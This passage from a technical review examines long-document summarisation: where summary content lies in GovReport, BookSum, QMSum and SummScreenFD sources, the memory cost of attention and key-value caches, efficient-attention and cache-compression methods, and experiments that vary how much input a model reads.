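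SummScreenFD recaps also share most of their words with their sources but few of their phrases. Chen and colleagues found that 82% of the words in a recap occur in the transcript, slightly more than the 81% for CNN/DailyMail. For four-word sequences, the share is 1.3%, compared with 17.2% for CNN/DailyMail and 1.5% for XSum. The share is lower than XSum's even though a transcript is more than 17 times as long as an XSum article and so offers many more chances of an accidental match.

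In BookSum, the share of new sequences is highest for paragraphs, lower for chapters and lowest for books, probably partly because longer sources lead to more accidental matches.

### Where the summarised content lies

If most of what a summary needs came early in a document, a model could ignore the rest with little effect on the summary, as it can with news articles. Researchers have tried to check whether the needed content comes early by finding where the summary's words appear in the source.

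Huang and colleagues measured how key information is spread through a document using salient bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words that also occur in the reference summary. They divided each document into ten equal parts and counted how many different salient bigrams had appeared by the end of each part. In GovReport, more than 18% of salient bigrams first appear in the second half of the document, compared with about 10% in arXiv. They concluded that key information is spread throughout the GovReport documents.

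The 18% also means that about four-fifths of the salient bigrams have appeared by the midpoint. The method counts only first appearances, so the content is not necessarily concentrated in the first half. If occurrences are placed at random, the chance that a bigram first appears in the second half is 50% if it occurs once, 25% if it occurs twice and 12.5% if it occurs three times. The 18% could therefore come from content that is evenly distributed but repeated two or three times, or from content that is mentioned once and mostly early.

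For BookSum, Kryściński and colleagues used a measure from *BIGPATENT* (2019), which introduced a dataset of US patents. The measure divides the source into quarters and gives the percentage of the summary's distinct words, excluding very common ones such as "the", that occur in each quarter. A word can count in more than one quarter. At every level of BookSum, the percentages are fairly similar across the quarters, while in CNN/DailyMail and the scientific papers most of these words occur in the first quarter.

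For patents, the measured spread of salient content depends heavily on the method. *BIGPATENT* found a fairly even distribution, with only 6% more salient words in the first quarter than in the others. Huang and colleagues grouped the same dataset with arXiv as heavily biased towards the beginning, with only about 10% of salient bigrams first appearing in the second half. Both findings can be right if patents introduce their main terms early and keep repeating them. Repetition may also make the salient content in BookSum look more evenly spread than it is. The name "Dashwood" appears throughout *Sense and Sensibility*, and would make the quarters look alike even if a summary dealt mainly with the opening chapters.

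*On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) counted every occurrence of each reference bigram, not just the first, in 20 equal parts of the source. It found some lead bias in GovReport and all its other datasets except XSum and Reddit-TIFU, a collection of online posts. GovReport's content thus appears less concentrated at the start than that of arXiv papers, though not evenly distributed.

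*SCROLLS* measures how spread out the summarised content is in the source by taking the standard deviation of the positions at which the reference's bigrams first occur there. In an invented example, the 21-word source is "Auditors found waste in two programmes. The agency disputed the figures. Congress held hearings in March. The auditors urged new rules." and the reference is "Auditors found waste and urged new rules." The standard deviation is taken over the positions of the four bigrams that the texts share. "Auditors found" and "found waste" start at words 1 and 2 of the source, and "urged new" and "new rules" start at words 19 and 20.

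1. The reference has six bigrams. "Waste and" and "and urged" do not occur in the source, so they drop out.
2. The other four first occur at words 1, 2, 19 and 20. Their average position is 10.5.
3. Their distances from that average are 9.5, 8.5, 8.5 and 9.5. The mean of the squared distances is 81.25, and its square root, the spread, is 9.0 words.

If the sentence about new rules came second in the source, the positions would be 1, 2, 9 and 10, and the spread would fall to 4.0.

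In the three summarisation datasets in *SCROLLS*, the spread is far larger than in CNN/DailyMail and, on average, 1.5 to 2 times as large as in arXiv. Document length explains some of the difference. If bigrams fell at random positions, the spread would be about 29% of the document's length, so it would grow in proportion to length. Going by the dataset papers, GovReport and QMSum sources are about 1.5 times as long as arXiv papers, which could account for most of their difference from arXiv. SummScreenFD transcripts are only about 1.3 times as long, so a spread at least 1.5 times that of arXiv would be better evidence that recaps draw on distant scenes.

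### Shared words and combined passages

All these methods use shared words or bigrams to locate the source of a summary's content, but these often match in places the content did not come from. If the reference in the example began "The auditors found", the bigram "the auditors" would match at word 17 and the spread would change from 9.0 to 8.5, although the summary would mean the same. In a real report, a bigram such as "of the" is likely to match near the beginning, whatever the summary is about.

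A large spread also does not prove that a model has to combine distant passages. In the example, the model could copy half of the first sentence and half of the last without relating them. A summary of twenty separate findings would have a large spread even if each of its sentences drew on only one paragraph.

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) distinguishes scope (how much information a task requires) from dispersion (how hard that information is to find). Information is harder to find if it is worded obscurely, surrounded by irrelevant text or stated in few places. Spread measures only part of this difficulty, because it doesn't count later repetitions of a fact, which would give a model another chance to find it.

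Input length is not a reliable measure of scope or dispersion. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) examined 6,550 questions from 17 long-text tasks and found that those with longer inputs tended to have slightly smaller scope (a correlation of −0.24) and slightly lower dispersion (−0.18). Input length had almost no relation to the number of reasoning steps.

Some of the content that requires combining passages does not show up in these counts. Chen and colleagues give an example from the western series *Hell on Wheels*. The recap says that Cullen escapes from a man called the Swede and goes to Durant's office. In the transcript, the escape is in lines 251 to 257, and he appears at Durant's door only in line 411. He is named Bohannon in those lines, so a search for "Cullen escapes" would not find them.

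The spread measure can also miss totals. Suppose a report mentions waste of $2 million in one chapter and $3 million in another, and its summary gives the total as $5 million. A model has to connect two distant passages to produce that total, but the measure leaves it out if the figure appears nowhere in the report.

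## Why long inputs strain a model's memory

To add up two figures from different chapters of a report, a model has to relate words that may be thousands of tokens apart. It does this through attention, which in its standard form compares every token with every other, so a source ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. In 2021, the number of comparisons kept most models from processing a whole report from GovReport.

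### Attention step by step

A model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. From this vector it computes three more, called the query, the key and the value. Attention compares the query of one token with the keys of others to decide how much of each value to use. For a source of *n* tokens, it updates each token as follows:

1. It calculates a score for every token in the source, by multiplying the query with that token's key number by number, adding up the results and dividing by √d, where *d* is the length of a key.
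2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Each weight is e raised to the score, divided by the sum of these powers for all *n* tokens. This step is known as softmax.
3. It multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

In an invented example, a token has scores of 1, 0 and 2 with three tokens, whose values are the single numbers 4, 8 and 2. Raising e to each score gives 2.72, 1 and 7.39, and dividing these by their sum gives weights of 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The output, the weighted sum of the values, is 3.03. This is fairly close to the third token's value of 2 because that token has the largest weight.

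Each of the *n* tokens needs *n* weights, which makes a matrix of n² numbers. A model also runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, and each head has its own queries, keys, values and matrix.

The matrix takes up memory because standard software stores it during the calculation. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that writes all the scores to the main memory of the graphics processor (GPU), reads them back to compute the weights, then writes out the weights and reads them back to combine the values. Training takes more memory because the program goes back through the layers after the model has made its predictions, and it needs the weights from every layer to work out how each parameter should change. When a model is only writing a summary, the program can discard one layer's matrix before it starts on the next.

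### The 70 GB report

BART has an encoder, which reads the source, and a decoder, which writes the summary. According to Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning BART on a single document of 10,000 tokens takes 70 GB for attention within the encoder. They do not break the figure down, but the large version of BART has 12 encoder layers with 16 heads each, and a weight normally takes 4 bytes:

10,000² × 16 heads × 12 layers × 4 bytes = 76.8 billion bytes

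Programmers often measure memory in units of 2³⁰ bytes, or about 1.07 billion, and in those units the result is 71.5. The close match suggests that Huang and colleagues counted one matrix per head. A program that kept both the scores and the weights would need about twice as much memory. Huang and colleagues trained their models on either one GPU with 48 GB of memory or two with 24 GB each.

The same formula gives the memory for other lengths:

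| Input | Tokens | Encoder attention in training |
|---|---|---|
| BART's usual maximum | 1,024 | 0.8 GB |
| A long report | 10,000 | 77 GB |
| Average BookSum book, at one token per word | 112,885 | 9.8 TB |
| Average BookSum book, in actual tokens | 139,219 | 14.9 TB |
| Longest BookSum book | 642,376 | 317 TB |

The 10,000-token report is about ten times as long as BART's usual maximum but needs 95 times as much memory. When the model is not being trained, the program has to hold only one layer's matrices at a time, which reduces the memory needed for the report from 77 GB to 6.4 GB. An average book would still need more than 800 GB.

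BART also limits input length because it has learned vectors for only the first 1,024 positions. Huang and colleagues had to add vectors for later positions, starting from random numbers. By the formula above, 2,048 tokens would take only 3.2 GB, so the 1,024-token limit in fine-tuning was probably due more to the missing position vectors than to GPU memory.

The decoder has a second cost, because each token of the summary also attends to the whole source. This is encoder-decoder attention, and its matrix has *m* × *n* weights for a summary of *m* tokens. Huang and colleagues put it at 8 GB for the same document. They give no summary length, but 1,024 tokens would fit:

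1,024 × 10,000 × 16 heads × 12 layers × 4 bytes = 7.9 billion bytes

For a summary of fixed length, this cost grows only in proportion to the source.

### Cheaper attention in the encoder

Most of the 10,000 × 10,000 weights are very small, so researchers looked for ways to calculate only some of them. Huang and colleagues compared the main methods on GovReport:

- **Sliding window.** Each token attends only to its neighbours, half of them before it and half after. A variant learns the width of the window for each head.
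- **Global tokens.** The first tokens of the source attend to every token, and every token attends to them. Huang and colleagues chose the opening because it often contains important information.
- **Strides.** Each token attends to every *s*-th token, which gives it a thin sample of the whole source.
- **Random attention.** The program divides the source into blocks and lets the tokens in each block attend to another block picked at random.
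- **Low-rank projection.** A method called Linformer blends the *n* keys into a much smaller number of mixed keys, does the same with the values, and lets every token attend to the mixtures. It needs extra parameters, and their number grows with the length of the source.
- **Hashing.** Random projections sort queries and keys into buckets so that similar ones tend to end up together. Tokens attend only within their bucket. Similar tokens can still be separated by chance, so the program repeats the sorting several times.
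- **Sinkhorn sorting.** The program divides the source into blocks, and a small network learns to rearrange them. Each token attends to its own block and a neighbouring one, which may come from a distant part of the source.

To compare the methods fairly, Huang and colleagues cut every report to 1,024 tokens and chose the main settings so that each token had about 256 weights. They tested global tokens, strides and random attention only with a sliding window. The table's memory figures are for 10,000 tokens with the same settings, including 128 global or random tokens and a stride of 8.

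| Encoder attention | Weights per head | Memory at 10,000 tokens | ROUGE-1 at 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | n² | 77 GB | 52.8 |
| Sliding window | 256n | 2.0 GB | 50.8 |
| Window and global tokens | 512n | 3.9 GB | 51.2 |
| Window and strides | 256n + n²/8 | 11.6 GB | 51.5 |
| Window and random attention | 384n | 2.9 GB | 51.5 |
| Low-rank projection | 256n | 2.0 GB | 50.7 |
| Hashing | 256n | 2.0 GB | 52.0 |
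| Sinkhorn sorting | 256n | 2.0 GB | 53.0 |

Strided attention saves the least memory on long inputs because its memory use still grows with the square of the length. Sinkhorn sorting matched full attention with a quarter of the attention weights. That was 256 weights per token on a 1,024-token input, but the same 256 would be about one fortieth of the full set on a 10,000-token report, a much coarser approximation. Huang and colleagues did not run full attention at that length, so their results do not show how much accuracy Sinkhorn sorting would lose there.

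### HEPOS

These methods leave the decoder as the main memory problem. With Sinkhorn sorting, the encoder's attention takes 2.0 GB for a 10,000-token report, while encoder-decoder attention still takes 7.9 GB. A sliding window would not help much here, because a word in the summary has no natural position in the source on which to centre the window, and its sentence may draw on any chapter.

Huang and colleagues therefore designed HEPOS (head-wise positional strides), which divides the source among the decoder's attention heads. With a stride of *s*, head *h* attends to source token *i* only if *i* − *h* is a multiple of *s*. For example, with four heads and a stride of 2, heads 1 and 3 attend to the odd-numbered tokens, and heads 2 and 4 attend to the even-numbered ones. Huang and colleagues' comparison used BART's 16 heads and a stride of 4, so each head attends to a quarter of the source,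 and four heads in every layer attend to each token.

Each summary token now has *n*/4 weights per head instead of *n*, so the 7.9 GB falls to 2.0 GB. Together with Sinkhorn sorting, this reduces the total for encoder and encoder-decoder attention from 85 GB to about 4 GB.

HEPOS relies on earlier findings that, in trained models, many heads do much the same work and a single head rarely attends to several tokens in a row. If so, when one head skips three out of four tokens, other heads should cover most of what it misses. HEPOS still lowered the per-sentence ROUGE-L from 50.1 to 48.5 at 1,024 tokens with full attention in the encoder. Low-rank projection, used in place of HEPOS, lowered it to 45.2, perhaps because blending the keys makes it hard to pick out one name or number.

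On the same GPU, adding HEPOS raised the maximum input from 5,120 to 10,240 tokens with Sinkhorn sorting and from 4,096 to 7,168 with hashing. The extra text raised ROUGE by more than the approximations had lowered it.

### Exact attention without the full matrix

FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, removed the main reason for these approximations by calculating every attention weight without storing the whole matrix.

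FlashAttention uses two kinds of GPU memory. The A100, a common GPU at the time, has 40 to 80 GB of main memory and about 20 MB of much faster memory on the chip. Standard attention spends most of its time moving the large matrix of attention weights to and from main memory. FlashAttention instead loads a small block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, calculates their part of the result and discards the weights before loading the next block.

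The difficulty lies in softmax, which divides by a sum over all tokens. The program does not know this sum until it has reached the last block. It therefore keeps a running total and corrects it whenever it finds a higher score. Take the earlier token with scores of 1, 0 and 2 and values of 4, 8 and 2, and suppose the first two scores are in one block and the third in another. In slightly simplified form, the calculation is:

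1. The highest score in the first block is 1. The program subtracts it from both scores, which keeps the powers of e from becoming too large. The powers are 1 and 0.368, so their sum is 1.368. The values multiplied by these powers add up to 4 + 0.368 × 8 = 6.94.
2. The second block has a higher score, 2. The program multiplies both totals by e^(1−2), or 0.368, which gives 0.503 and 2.55. It then adds 1 and 2 for the new token, for totals of 1.503 and 4.55.
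3. It divides 4.55 by 1.503 and gets 3.03, the same output as before.

In training, the program keeps only the highest score and the final sum for each token and head, and recalculates the attention weights when it needs them. For BART and a 10,000-token report, these values take about 15 million bytes in total, compared with 77 billion for the weights.

Recalculating the weights adds work but saves time. In a test of GPT-2, an early language model, on inputs of 1,024 tokens, the number of operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion. The data moved to and from main memory fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Dao and colleagues found that the method used up to 20 times less memory than other exact methods.

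The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the input's length, so a book of 112,885 tokens needs 127 times as much attention computation as a report of 10,000. Dao and colleagues found that some approximate methods ran faster than FlashAttention beyond about 1,000 tokens. Speed also depends on the chip. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes that the size of the fast memory varies between GPU generations and that older GPUs cannot use some later improvements.

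### Training on whole books

Besides attention weights, training keeps other intermediate results from each layer for every token, and for a whole book these can also fill a GPU's memory. Methods that could summarise a book were often still trained on only its first 16,000 tokens.

Saxena and colleagues avoid this truncation with gradient caching. They cut the source into chunks of 1,024 tokens, which BART's encoder reads separately, and the decoder then attends to all of them. An average book makes 136 chunks. At 0.8 GB each, standard attention within the chunks would take about 110 GB instead of 14.9 TB, but that is still more than one GPU holds. Gradient caching keeps the intermediate results of only one chunk at a time:

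1. The encoder reads the chunks. The program stores the final vector for each token and discards everything else.
2. The decoder predicts the reference summary from all the stored vectors. The program measures the error and calculates its gradient for each vector, which shows how a small change in the vector would change the error. It stores these gradients.
3. The encoder reads each chunk a second time, which restores the intermediate results. The program combines them with the stored gradients to find how the encoder's parameters should change, and adds up the changes from all chunks.

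This gives the same update as keeping every chunk in memory. If *J* is the error, *H*ₖ the vectors of chunk *k* and Θ the encoder's parameters, the chain rule of calculus splits the gradient into a sum:

∂J/∂Θ = Σₖ (∂J/∂Hₖ)(∂Hₖ/∂Θ)

Step 2 supplies the first factor for all chunks, and step 3 supplies the second for one chunk after another.

On a GPU with 80 GB of memory, the method used less than 20 GB for inputs of 100,000 tokens, while two earlier chunk-based methods, SLED and Unlimiformer, ran out of memory at around 20,000 tokens. Standard encoder-decoder attention would take 79 GB for a 100,000-token input and a 1,024-token summary, so the test presumably used shorter summaries or software that does not store the full attention matrix. The method reads the whole input twice, but this added little time. Its main weakness is that tokens in different chunks cannot attend to each other in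 the encoder, so the decoder has to make all the connections between them.

With BART-large, gradient caching scored 42.8 ROUGE-1 on BookSum's books, compared with 38.9 for SLED, which trained on at most 16,000 tokens. It also led on QMSum (38.9 to 34.2) and SummScreenFD (37.2 to 35.2), but trailed on GovReport (57.0 to 57.5). Most SummScreenFD transcripts are shorter than 16,000 tokens, so avoiding truncation can't explain most of the lead there.

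### The key-value cache

Most current language models have no separate encoder. They treat the instruction, the source and the summary as one sequence and predict each token from those before it. *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (Agrawal and Mayer, 2026) divides this process into two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and stores every token's keys and values at each layer. During decoding, it writes one token at a time, comparing only the new token's query with the stored keys.

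This store is the key-value cache. Without it, the model would have to process the whole source again for every word of the summary. Its size grows in proportion to the number of tokens:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model released on 20 November 2026, is a current example. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs, lists it with 48 layers, counting the repeated passes through some of them, and a cache of 192 KiB per token. Its 24 query heads share 8 key-value heads, which makes the cache a third of the size it would otherwise be. The catalogue's figure fits 128 numbers per head at 2 bytes each:

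2 × 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 196,608 bytes, or 192 KiB

This counts every layer as if it kept the whole text, but 40 of the 48 layers use a sliding window of 1,024 tokens, much like the one Huang and colleagues tested in BART. Software can delete older entries from those 40 and keep entries for the full text only in the other eight.

| Source | Tokens | Cache with every layer in full | Cache with older entries deleted |
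|---|---|---|---|
| Average GovReport report | 9,616 | 1.9 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Average BookSum book | 139,219 | 27.4 GB | 4.7 GB |
| Longest BookSum book | 642,376 | 126 GB | 21.2 GB |

These figures are estimates because the token counts come from other models' tokenisers. An average book is 14 times as long as an average report. It needs 14 times as much cache if every layer keeps the full text, and its full attention matrix would be 210 times as large. The model's 26.4 billion parameters take about 53 GB at 2 bytes each. A server stores the parameters once but needs a separate cache for each document it is working on, so the caches for ten average books processed at the same time would take 47 GB, even with the older entries deleted.

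### Smaller caches

One way to shrink a cache is to store each number less precisely. Agrawal and Mayer tested KIVI, which uses 2 or 4 bits per number instead of 16. On GovReport reports of more than 8,000 tokens, the 2-bit version made the cache 5.3 times smaller. The reduction is less than eightfold because KIVI also stores the range of each group of 32 numbers. If each range takes two 16-bit numbers, a group needs 64 + 32 = 96 bits instead of 512, which is a factor of 5.3.

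They tested MultiNews, a dataset for summarising several news articles together, but did not measure the quality of GovReport summaries. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, the ROUGE score was 27.2 with the full cache and 27.0 with 2-bit KIVI. It fell to 23.0 with SnapKV, which keeps full precision but deletes three quarters of the entries, and to 17.6 with a method that merges entries. Summarisation was the most sensitive to compression of the tasks they tried. A summary draws on many passages, while question answering often needs only a few. *KV²* (2026), which presents another compression method, likewise reports smaller benefits when useful evidence is spread across the text.

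Deleting entries can work much better if the program chooses them well. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to score each entry by how much worse the model's predictions would be without it. Their method, IndexMem++, always keeps the first four tokens and the latest 128, fills most of the remaining space with the highest-scoring entries and stores averages of the deleted ones. They cut inputs to 32,768 tokens and tested the method with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, on *LongBench*, a suite that includes samples from GovReport and QMSum.

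| Method | Cache kept | GovReport | QMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100% | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| IndexMem++ | 50% | 33.6 | 24.5 |
| IndexMem++ | 25% | 32.1 | 23.3 |
| TrimKV | 25% | 32.9 | 23.7 |
| SnapKV | 25% | 29.5 | 21.4 |
| KeyDiff | 25% | 21.9 | 21.5 |

IndexMem++ scored the same with half the cache and about 1.5 points lower on GovReport with a quarter of it. TrimKV, an earlier method that also learns which entries to keep, scored slightly higher on both datasets. SnapKV keeps the entries that the last tokens of the prompt attend to most, and KeyDiff keeps the keys that differ most from the others.

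TrimKV can keep 98% of the full-cache score on GovReport even though it loses much of the detail in a source. In a synthetic test, the model had to find one record among more than a hundred similar ones. It succeeded 99.6% of the time with the full cache, but only 4.4% with TrimKV at a quarter of the size. This test is harder in one respect, because the program shrinks the cache before the model sees the question. Either the reports in GovReport repeat their main points often enough for those points to survive the deletions, or ROUGE captures little of what is lost.

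This kind of compression also doesn't reduce the computation or temporary memory needed for prefill, the model's first reading of the input, because it happens only afterwards (*Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, 2026). For the longer GovReport reports, Agrawal and Mayer found that Llama took 1.40 seconds to produce its first token with the full cache and 1.45 seconds with SnapKV.

### Adding a working memory

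*Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps the full cache and adds a temporary memory, which is a small set of extra weights. Before the model writes its answer, the method trains these weights by having the model predict the source's tokens. The program resets them for the next document.

Training on every passage equally would be slow, so the method first splits the source into chunks of 1,024 tokens. For each chunk, it compares the model's predictions using all the preceding text with its predictions using only the last 512 tokens. Chunks where the two differ most depend on distant text, so they receive more training steps. Every chunk gets at least one step if there are enough steps available.

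With 32 steps, Qwen3-4B's score on GovReport in the zero-shot suite *ZeroSCROLLS* rose from 24.8 to 35.8, and with eight steps it reached 34.2. But its QMSum score fell from 11.2 to 9.2. Two other sizes of the model gained between 7 and 9 points on GovReport, and their QMSum scores rose by 3.8 points for the smaller one and 0.2 for the larger.

Mei and colleagues attribute the difference to government reports concentrating their key findings in certain sections, while meetings require even coverage. This fits poorly with measurements of GovReport, in which salient word pairs continue to appear throughout the reports. Another possible explanation is that training on a report makes its wording more likely in the summary. This would help on GovReport, whose references copy long phrases from their sources, but the wording of a spoken meeting would not help a model match a tidy written paragraph.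 An experiment that scored the summaries on content rather than shared words could distinguish between these explanations.

### What still comes close to the limit

Inkling 2 Mini has a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. An average source from GovReport, QMSum or SummScreenFD fills about 1% of it, and even the longest GovReport report takes up less than a third. BookSum's whole books take up more, with the average one filling 13% of the window and the longest 61%.

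In 2022, Koh and colleagues defined a long document as one that the best models for ordinary documents could not process effectively because of hardware or model limits. They noted that researchers had once considered CNN/DailyMail articles long. On length alone, most sources in GovReport, QMSum and SummScreenFD no longer count as long either. Whole books remain a problem for smaller models still in use. Llama 3.1 8B has a window of about 128,000 tokens, slightly less than an average BookSum book, and the 32,768-token limit in Gu and colleagues' experiments would cut off more than three quarters of such a book.

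## Experiments that vary how much of the text a model reads

Researchers have tested whether leaving out part of a document, such as three quarters of a book, makes the summary worse. They have truncated documents at different lengths, picked out the passages that a summary needs, and divided documents into parts that a model reads one at a time. The truncation experiments date from 2021 to 2023 and used models that could read at most 16,384 tokens, so their results apply to an earlier generation of models.

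### Truncating government reports

In 2021, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BART on GovReport with different input limits. A model that read the first 1,024 tokens of each report, roughly a tenth of the average length, scored 52.8 on ROUGE-1. One that read up to 10,240 tokens, slightly more than the average length, scored 56.9.

The two models also calculate attention differently. The 1,024-token model uses full attention, while the 10,240-token model uses Sinkhorn sorting and HEPOS, which save memory but lose some accuracy. Huang and colleagues also trained the memory-saving design on 1,024-token inputs, and it scored 51.3. When both models use this design, the extra text adds 5.5 points rather than 4.0. The table also has this comparison for their other attention methods, all with full attention in the decoder.

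| Attention method | ROUGE-1 at 1,024 tokens | Longer input | ROUGE-1 at that length | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn sorting with HEPOS | 51.3 | 10,240 | 56.9 | +5.5 |
| Sinkhorn sorting | 53.0 | 5,120 | 55.5 | +2.5 |
| Hashing | 52.0 | 4,096 | 54.8 | +2.8 |
| Window and strides | 51.5 | 4,096 | 54.3 | +2.8 |
| Low-rank projection | 50.7 | 3,072 | 44.8 | −5.9 |

Low-rank projection performed worse when the model read more text, probably because each of its mixed keys then combined more tokens. A longer input helps only if the model can still pick out individual facts.

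The results on PubMed's scientific papers suggest that the gains on GovReport come from the added text. PubMed papers average about 3,000 words, so most fit into 5,120 tokens. Sinkhorn sorting scored 48.0 on PubMed with 5,120 tokens, and adding HEPOS and doubling the input to 10,240 tokens left the score almost unchanged at 47.9. On GovReport, where many reports exceed 5,120 tokens, the same changes raised the score from 55.5 to 56.9.

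Huang and colleagues also tested the trained 10,240-token model, without retraining it, on reports truncated to different lengths. ROUGE-2 rose consistently as the model read more text. Using a single model avoids differences between separately trained models, but a model trained on long reports may handle short extracts badly, which would exaggerate the benefit of reading more.

Ten times as much input produced only modest gains, raising ROUGE-1 by about a tenth and ROUGE-2 by almost a fifth. These gains may matter more to readers than the scores suggest, since human judges saw improvement especially in the recommendations, which often come late in a report. In a published example about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, the 1,024-token model wrote that officials had given states guidance on using data from an automated system, a statement Huang and colleagues mark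 as unfaithful to the report.

### BART and LED at several lengths

The experiments in *SCROLLS*, from 2022, gave less consistent results. *SCROLLS* fine-tuned the smaller "base" versions of BART and LED on each dataset. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Model | Maximum input in tokens | GovReport | QMSum | SummScreenFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 256 | 41.9 | 29.9 | 24.5 |
| BART | 512 | 45.6 | 29.5 | 26.3 |
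| BART | 1,024 | 47.9 | 30.2 | 27.2 |
| LED | 1,024 | 40.9 | 24.6 | 22.7 |
| LED | 4,096 | 52.5 | 26.6 | 23.0 |
| LED | 16,384 | 56.2 | 25.1 | 24.2 |

On GovReport, LED's score rose 15.3 points when its input increased from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, and three quarters of that gain came by 4,096 tokens. On SummScreenFD, the same increase added only 1.5 points, and on QMSum, LED scored highest with 4,096 tokens. BART with 1,024 tokens beat LED with 16,384 by 5.1 points on QMSum and 3.0 on SummScreenFD.

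BART's QMSum scores barely changed as its input grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens. This does not show that the rest of the meeting is unimportant, because the average meeting has about 13,300 tokens. Even the longest of these inputs covers only about 8% of that, and the passage that answers a query usually lies elsewhere. *SCROLLS* places the query before the transcript, so every input included it. Much of BART's score probably comes from the wording of the query and the typical style of the references.

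### Why extra text sometimes added little

The table is direct evidence that LED's training was weak. At 1,024 tokens, BART and LED read the same text, and LED starts from BART's parameters, yet LED scored 7.0 points lower on GovReport, 5.6 on QMSum and 4.5 on SummScreenFD. *SCROLLS* suggests that LED may be "under-optimized". If so, part of LED's large gain on GovReport with longer input only makes up for its low score at 1,024 tokens. BART's best score on GovReport was 47.9, which is 8.3 points below the best long-input result.

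*SCROLLS* also points to the size of the datasets. LED had no further pre-training on long texts, so it had to learn to work with sliding windows during fine-tuning. It clearly beat BART only on the two largest datasets in the suite, GovReport (19,402 examples) and NarrativeQA (71,187 questions about books and film scripts). SummScreenFD has 4,348 examples and QMSum about 1,800.

However, BART-large, which Saxena and colleagues trained with gradient caching, scored at least 12 points above LED's best on both QMSum and SummScreenFD. It is a bigger model than the ones in the table, so the comparison is not direct, but the result shows that a model could learn much more from these small training sets than LED did.

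Summary length could also explain why GovReport benefited most. Its long references cover many findings, so each additional chapter gives a model more facts that may appear in the reference. A QMSum reference is short and usually concerns one part of a meeting, so most of the additional text is irrelevant to it. Summary length cannot explain LED's success on NarrativeQA, where the average answer has fewer than five words, but dataset size is consistent with both that result and GovReport's.

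In 2023, Shaham and colleagues varied the input length for two models without fine-tuning them. The models were Flan-T5, an open model with 11 billion parameters, and Claude 1.3, an early commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers cut documents that were too long and added a note telling the model that the rest was missing. Each summarisation score in the table is the geometric mean of three ROUGE scores. The QuALITY column gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on stories and articles of about 4,200 words.

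| Model | Maximum input in tokens | GovReport | QMSum | SummScreenFD | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 1,024 | 12.1 | 10.1 | 9.4 | 53.2 |
| Flan-T5 | 2,048 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 59.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 4,096 | 17.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 70.8 |
| Flan-T5 | 8,192 | 17.6 | 11.0 | 7.8 | 75.2 |
| Claude 1.3 | 4,096 | 23.0 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 76.8 |
| Claude 1.3 | 8,000 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 16.1 | 84.8 |

Claude improved slightly on all three summarisation datasets as it read more of the text. Flan-T5, which was trained on much shorter inputs, improved on GovReport but got worse on SummScreenFD when inputs exceeded 2,048 tokens.

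Both models answered many more QuALITY questions correctly when given more of the text, so they were able to use later passages. This makes an inability to process the longer input a less likely reason that their summaries changed so little. The comparison is imperfect because a multiple-choice question specifies what information is needed, while a request for a summary leaves the choice of content to the model.

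Short outputs also lowered the scores on GovReport. Shaham and colleagues asked for a one-page summary, and all the models wrote summaries shorter than the references. If a model writes 200 words and the reference has 490, recall is at most 41% even when every word matches, so ROUGE-1 cannot exceed 58. A short summary also has little room for material from the later chapters, even if the model reads the whole report.

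When giving a model more of a document makes no difference to its summary, either the extra text contained nothing the summary needed or the model failed to find and use the relevant parts. Truncation experiments alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Giving the model the relevant passages directly comes closer to doing so, because the model no longer has to find them.

### Selecting passages from a meeting

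Zhong and colleagues designed a two-stage method for QMSum in 2021, which they called locate-then-summarise. One model, the locator, selects the turns of a meeting that bear on the query. Another, the summariser, reads the query and those turns. The locator works as follows:

1. BERT, a standard language model of the time, represents each word of a turn as a vector. Its parameters stay fixed during training.
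2. A convolutional network, which detects short patterns of neighbouring words, condenses these vectors into one for the whole turn. The program adds a vector for the speaker.
3. The same network produces a vector for the query.
4. Another small network uses the vectors to give each turn a score. The program keeps the turns with the highest scores, up to a sixth of the meeting.

The locator learns from the passages that QMSum's annotators marked as relevant to each query. Zhong and colleagues used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the marked text it recovered. The locator scored 72.5%, compared with 58.9% for a random sixth of the turns and 73.8% for a random third. Random selection did well because people in meetings repeat themselves. Choosing the turns whose BERT vectors were most similar to the query's scored 56.0%, worse than choosing at random.

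They then tested three summarisers. Two of them, the pointer-generator network that See, Liu and Manning had developed for news and the base version of BART, read at most 2,048 tokens. The third, HMNet, was built for meetings and can handle longer inputs because it first processes each turn and then the sequence of turns. The table gives their ROUGE-1 scores.

| Summariser | Without the locator | Passages chosen by the locator | Passages marked by annotators |
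|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator network | 28.7 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| BART | 29.2 | 31.7 | 32.2 |
| HMNet | – | 32.3 | 36.1 |

A sixth of an average meeting is about 2,200 tokens, close to the 2,048 that BART could read anyway, so the locator changed which part of the meeting BART read more than how much of it. The 2.5-point gain is evidence that relevant passages help, but Zhong and colleagues report no results for a summariser trained on a random sixth of each meeting, which would have been a useful control. Their random baseline for summaries outputs ten unedited turns from the meeting. Its score of 12.0 mainly shows how little raw speech resembles a written summary.

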